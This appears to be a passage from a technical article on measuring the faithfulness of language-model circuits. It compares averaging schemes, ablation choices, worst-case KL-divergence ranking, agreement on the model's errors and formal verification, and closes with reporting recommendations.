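For pair i, let $q_i(N)$ be the change in the full network's output measure when the input goes from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. Let $q_i(C)$ be the same change when counterfactual activations replace everything outside the circuit. The faithfulness ratio for that pair is $q_i(C)/q_i(N)$, and there are two ways to average it:

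$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i q_i(C)}{\sum_i q_i(N)} \qquad\qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{q_i(C)}{q_i(N)}.$$

With these invented values, they give very different answers:

| Pair | Full network | Circuit | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 16 |

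The circuit misses by 0.3 on pair 4, about as much as on the others, but the full network's effect on that pair is so small that the ratio is 16. The ratio of means is 8.42/9.02, or 0.93, while the mean of ratios is 4.68. If the circuit had missed pair 4 by 0.3 in the other direction, the ratio of means would have been 0.87 and the mean of ratios −2.83.

The ratio of means is steadier because it weights each pair's ratio by the full network's effect, so pair 4 gets only 0.2% of the weight. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues prefer it for this reason. They add that discovery methods sum edge scores over pairs, so the resulting circuits are meant for the summed effect. The drawback is that a circuit's behavior on prompts where the model is nearly undecided barely affects the score.

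### How ablation choices change the score

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the hand-built IOI circuit depends on how they measured it. They replaced whole heads with mean activations, kept the circuit's heads intact only at certain token positions, and took a ratio of means. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied these choices in 2024 and found that each one moved the score:

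| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | higher |
| Resample activations instead of using means | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the means | higher |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA | higher |
| Take the mean of ratios | higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different procedures, so their published scores were not comparable.

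The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. A correct circuit can omit this edge under resampling, which leaves the information intact, but must include it if ablation sets the edge to zero, which destroys the information. Three discovery methods recovered the known circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation as the methods used.

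*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. It edited reference circuits to make candidates of equal size, then compared their faithfulness with how well they reproduced the model's behaviour on new data. The worse circuit sometimes had the higher faithfulness score, whether the replacement activations were zeros, means or values from other prompts. When zero ablation misranked two candidates, the higher-scoring one did about 25 percentage points worse on new data, in both the greater-than task and a task about acronyms.

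Miller and colleagues also scored the IOI circuit on individual prompts. With the procedure held fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and urged researchers to report both average and worst-case performance.

### Extreme ratios and small effects

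Wu and colleagues replied in 2026 that the most extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. For example, a score of 20,000% could mean that the circuit's logit difference is 2 and the full model's is 0.01.

They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from 1, on agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor match with an averaged circuit couldn't explain a high score. Most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20.

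They then dropped the division and measured the plain gap, $|q_i(C) - q_i(N)|$. The worst ratios occurred on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the effect. This is evidence against the extreme ratios coming from circuits that behaved very differently from the model, which should have produced unusually large gaps on those prompts.

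Wu and colleagues also explain why the gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the effect. When the effect is weaker, the contributions of the most important edges fall much more than those of minor edges. Suppose the main edges contribute 3.0 and the rest 0.3 on one prompt, but 0.1 and 0.2 on another. A circuit of just the main edges keeps 91% of the effect on the first prompt and 33% on the second, although the gap is smaller on the second (0.2 instead of 0.3).

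The correlations held fairly well across templates, circuit sizes and two models, with some exceptions. On greater-than, the gap first rose with the size of the effect and then fell. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated that correlation without the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects.

The ratio for a single prompt can also change erratically as the circuit grows. The prompt with the extreme score had an unfaithfulness of 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but about 80 with some larger circuits. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by chance, so Wu and colleagues recommend assigning each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger one.

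This is a convincing explanation of the figures in the tens of thousands of percent, but it doesn't rule out that the circuits fail on individual inputs. Even with a correlation across prompts, a few gaps can be large. Wu and colleagues also found circuits for single prompts or single templates, while researchers use the hand-built IOI circuit to explain 15 templates in two name orders. A small gap can also matter. If the circuit in the table had given −0.28 on pair 4 instead of 0.32, it might well have favored the wrong name where the model narrowly favored the right one.

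A low faithfulness score can also reflect a task variant that is harder for the model, so Rai and colleagues advise comparing any drop in faithfulness between variants with the model's own accuracy on them.

### Ranking pairs by divergence

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a measure that doesn't divide by the model's effect. They compared the full model's probabilities for the next token, $P_N$, with the circuit's, $P_C$, using the KL divergence:

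$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t P_N(t)\,\log\frac{P_N(t)}{P_C(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.6 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.8 means a probability of about 0.015%.

They tested published circuits for IOI, greater-than and the docstring task, in which a four-layer model predicts the next parameter name in Python documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 counterfactual inputs and ranked the million pairs by divergence. In these unmatched pairs, two IOI prompts could differ in their places and objects as well as their names. They then repeated the test with a million matched pairs, which differed only in the ways the original studies allowed.

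| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst | Worst, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | unmatched | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| IOI | unmatched | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| Greater-than | unmatched | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

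Matching lowers the averages a great deal, but the docstring and IOI circuits still perform very badly on some pairs. The greater-than circuit performs well. Its worst matched pair is 8.5 standard deviations from the mean only because the standard deviation is tiny, and that pair's divergence of 0.60 is about the average for IOI. On its ten worst matched pairs, the circuit's top answers were all valid years. Distance in standard deviations is therefore misleading unless the divergence is also given.

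In one of the worst matched IOI prompts, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model outputs "Stephen" and the circuit outputs "Jacob". The published logits imply that the model's logit for "Stephen" is at least 3.4 higher than its logit for "Jacob", a difference close to its average on IOI, while the circuit's logit for "Jacob" is at least 6.6 higher than its logit for "Stephen". The gap between the model and the circuit is therefore at least 10 logits. The normalisation argument can't explain this gap, because the model is not close to undecided on this prompt. Wu and colleagues mention that their experiments with KL divergence led to similar conclusions, but they give no figures.

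KL divergence can be large even when both distributions have the same top answer. In the worst unmatched greater-than pairs, the starting year was usually 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, and the counterfactual year ended in "01", which allows almost any. The circuit spread its probability more widely than the model did, but its top answer was still the same. The worst pairs are therefore worth reading as well as ranking.

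Reading the worst-case inputs can also suggest what a circuit lacks. Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, although some involved a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs shared one counterfactual input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit usually output "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. The replacement activations introduced false information, so the failure may depend on that counterfactual input.

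### How many pairs to test

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many pairs are needed to put an upper limit on a percentile. Each independent pair has a 1% chance of falling above the true 99th percentile, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution. With 1,049 pairs, the sixth-largest divergence is at or above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A limit on the 99.9th percentile takes far more pairs, for example 31,236 for a tight limit with 99.9% confidence.

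These numbers apply only when every pair has its own clean and counterfactual input. A million pairs built from 1,000 inputs of each kind are not independent, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as only 1,000 pairs when calculating confidence.

Testing a sample of pairs does not bound the circuit's worst case, however large the sample is. If the circuit fails on one pair in 10,000, a test of 1,049 pairs has about a 90% chance of missing every failure.

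### Using the model's errors as a test

Ranking by divergence finds failures of any kind. The model's own mistakes are a more specific test, because a circuit that explains the model should give the same wrong answers. Average faithfulness says little about this, since mistakes are usually rare. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits from automated methods, like the hand-built IOI circuit, miss many of the model's errors. These are their IOI results under resampling:

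| Circuit | Average faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built (26 heads) | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| EdgePruning (about 260 edges) | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

EdgePruning's average is almost perfect, but its circuits reproduce fewer than one in five of the model's errors. The objective for all three automated methods was to match the model's full output distribution, so it did not reward the correct answer over the model's answer.

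One possible explanation, close to the normalisation argument, is that errors occur when the model is nearly undecided, so even a small gap can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model chose by a similar margin. For the hand-built circuit under mean ablation, agreement was 94.9% on the matched correct answers and 14.8% on the errors. Small margins therefore explain little of that result, but they explain more of others. For EAP-IG under resampling, matching reduced the difference from 46 percentage points to 22, and it removed the difference entirely for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

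The rarity of errors does not fully explain why the circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. On a set of hard science questions, errors made up 38% of the examples used to find a circuit for Gemma-2-2B, but the circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors. Giving errors half the total weight when running ACDC on IOI raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

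Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding components to the hand-built IOI circuit. They searched for attention heads, at particular token positions, that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors without disturbing its correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41% agreement on errors. The 63 additions made the circuit more than three times as large.

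The additions show that some of what the average hid is a real mechanism. In many of the recovered errors, information about the object being given changes the signals that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced this information with its value for the word "snack", the right name again scored higher on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. The original account of the IOI circuit gives the object no role, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found that the circuit's worst failures depended on it.

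This test only works when the model makes mistakes, so it can't be used on greater-than, where GPT-2 small's top answer is always valid. Both agreement rates are needed, because a small difference between them can also mean that the circuit has become worse at everything. For the hand-built docstring circuit, switching from means to resampling reduced the difference from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%. Even high agreement on errors doesn't prove that the circuit uses the right mechanism, since adding a constant to the repeated name's logit reproduces some of the model's errors.

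### Proofs over a bounded region

Sampling and ranking can't rule out failures on inputs that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove limits that hold for every input in a region. With constants in place of all activations outside the circuit, they require

$$\|f_C(z) - f_N(z)\| \leq \delta$$

for every input z within a small distance ε of some reference input, where $f_C$ and $f_N$ are the outputs of the circuit and the full network. To check this, they join the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than δ. Their discovery method starts with the full network and removes a component only if this proof still succeeds.

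Another version fixes the clean input and lets the replacement activations vary over every set of activations the network can produce on a continuous region of counterfactual inputs. The result therefore no longer depends on which counterfactuals a researcher sampled.

Hadad and colleagues tested both versions on four small vision networks. When the same search used sampled inputs instead of proofs, only 9.5–46.5% of the circuits, depending on the network, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33–63% still passed when the replacement activations varied. The proved circuits pass by construction, and in the tests over input regions they were on average at most 26% larger than those found by sampling. However, finding one took 3 to 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

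The proofs can also rule out the erratic behaviour that Wu and colleagues saw when they added edges. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a passing circuit if circuits must satisfy both versions, the counterfactual region includes the clean one, and mixing activations from different inputs never gives a combination outside the allowed set.

Their guarantee differs from that of Certified Circuits, which protects the choice of components against edits to the dataset but doesn't limit a fixed circuit's error on any input. Their guarantee holds only within the region covered by the proof. A small region around a photograph contains slightly altered versions of it, but most points near a prompt's embeddings don't correspond to any text. Verification programs can't yet handle current language models, so these proofs are most useful on small networks.

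### Matching the standard to the claim

The right standard depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Claim | Suitable standard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit accounts for the model's average behaviour on these inputs | Ratio of means | Rare failures and errors that cancel |
| The circuit matches the model on nearly all inputs of this kind | High percentile of the gap or divergence | The remaining inputs and other distributions |
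| The circuit is missing something | Worst cases from a search, confirmed on new inputs | How often the failure occurs |
| The circuit stays within a set tolerance everywhere in a region | Proof | Everything outside the region |

A circuit that lacks component D or E from the invented IOI example could easily pass the first standard. The mean absolute gap would expose the missing D, and a high percentile would expose the missing E.

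An average is not enough if a researcher wants to use a circuit to predict or control what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. For a language model, a realistic minimum is to report a high percentile of the circuit's error and search for failures. A bad worst case doesn't refute a claim about averages, though, and a bad result on a single strange pair may be due more to the counterfactual input than to the circuit.

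For a pooled circuit, a report should give:

- the ratio of means, with the circuit's size, the type of replacement activation, the token positions, and whether the test ablated edges or whole components
- the mean absolute gap without normalisation, next to the full model's mean effect
- the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of the gap or the KL divergence, with the number of independent pairs
- the ten or so worst pairs in full, with the model's and the circuit's top answers
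- agreement with the model on prompts it gets right and on prompts it gets wrong, with the number of each
- all of these figures separately for each template and corruption scheme, where there are enough pairs
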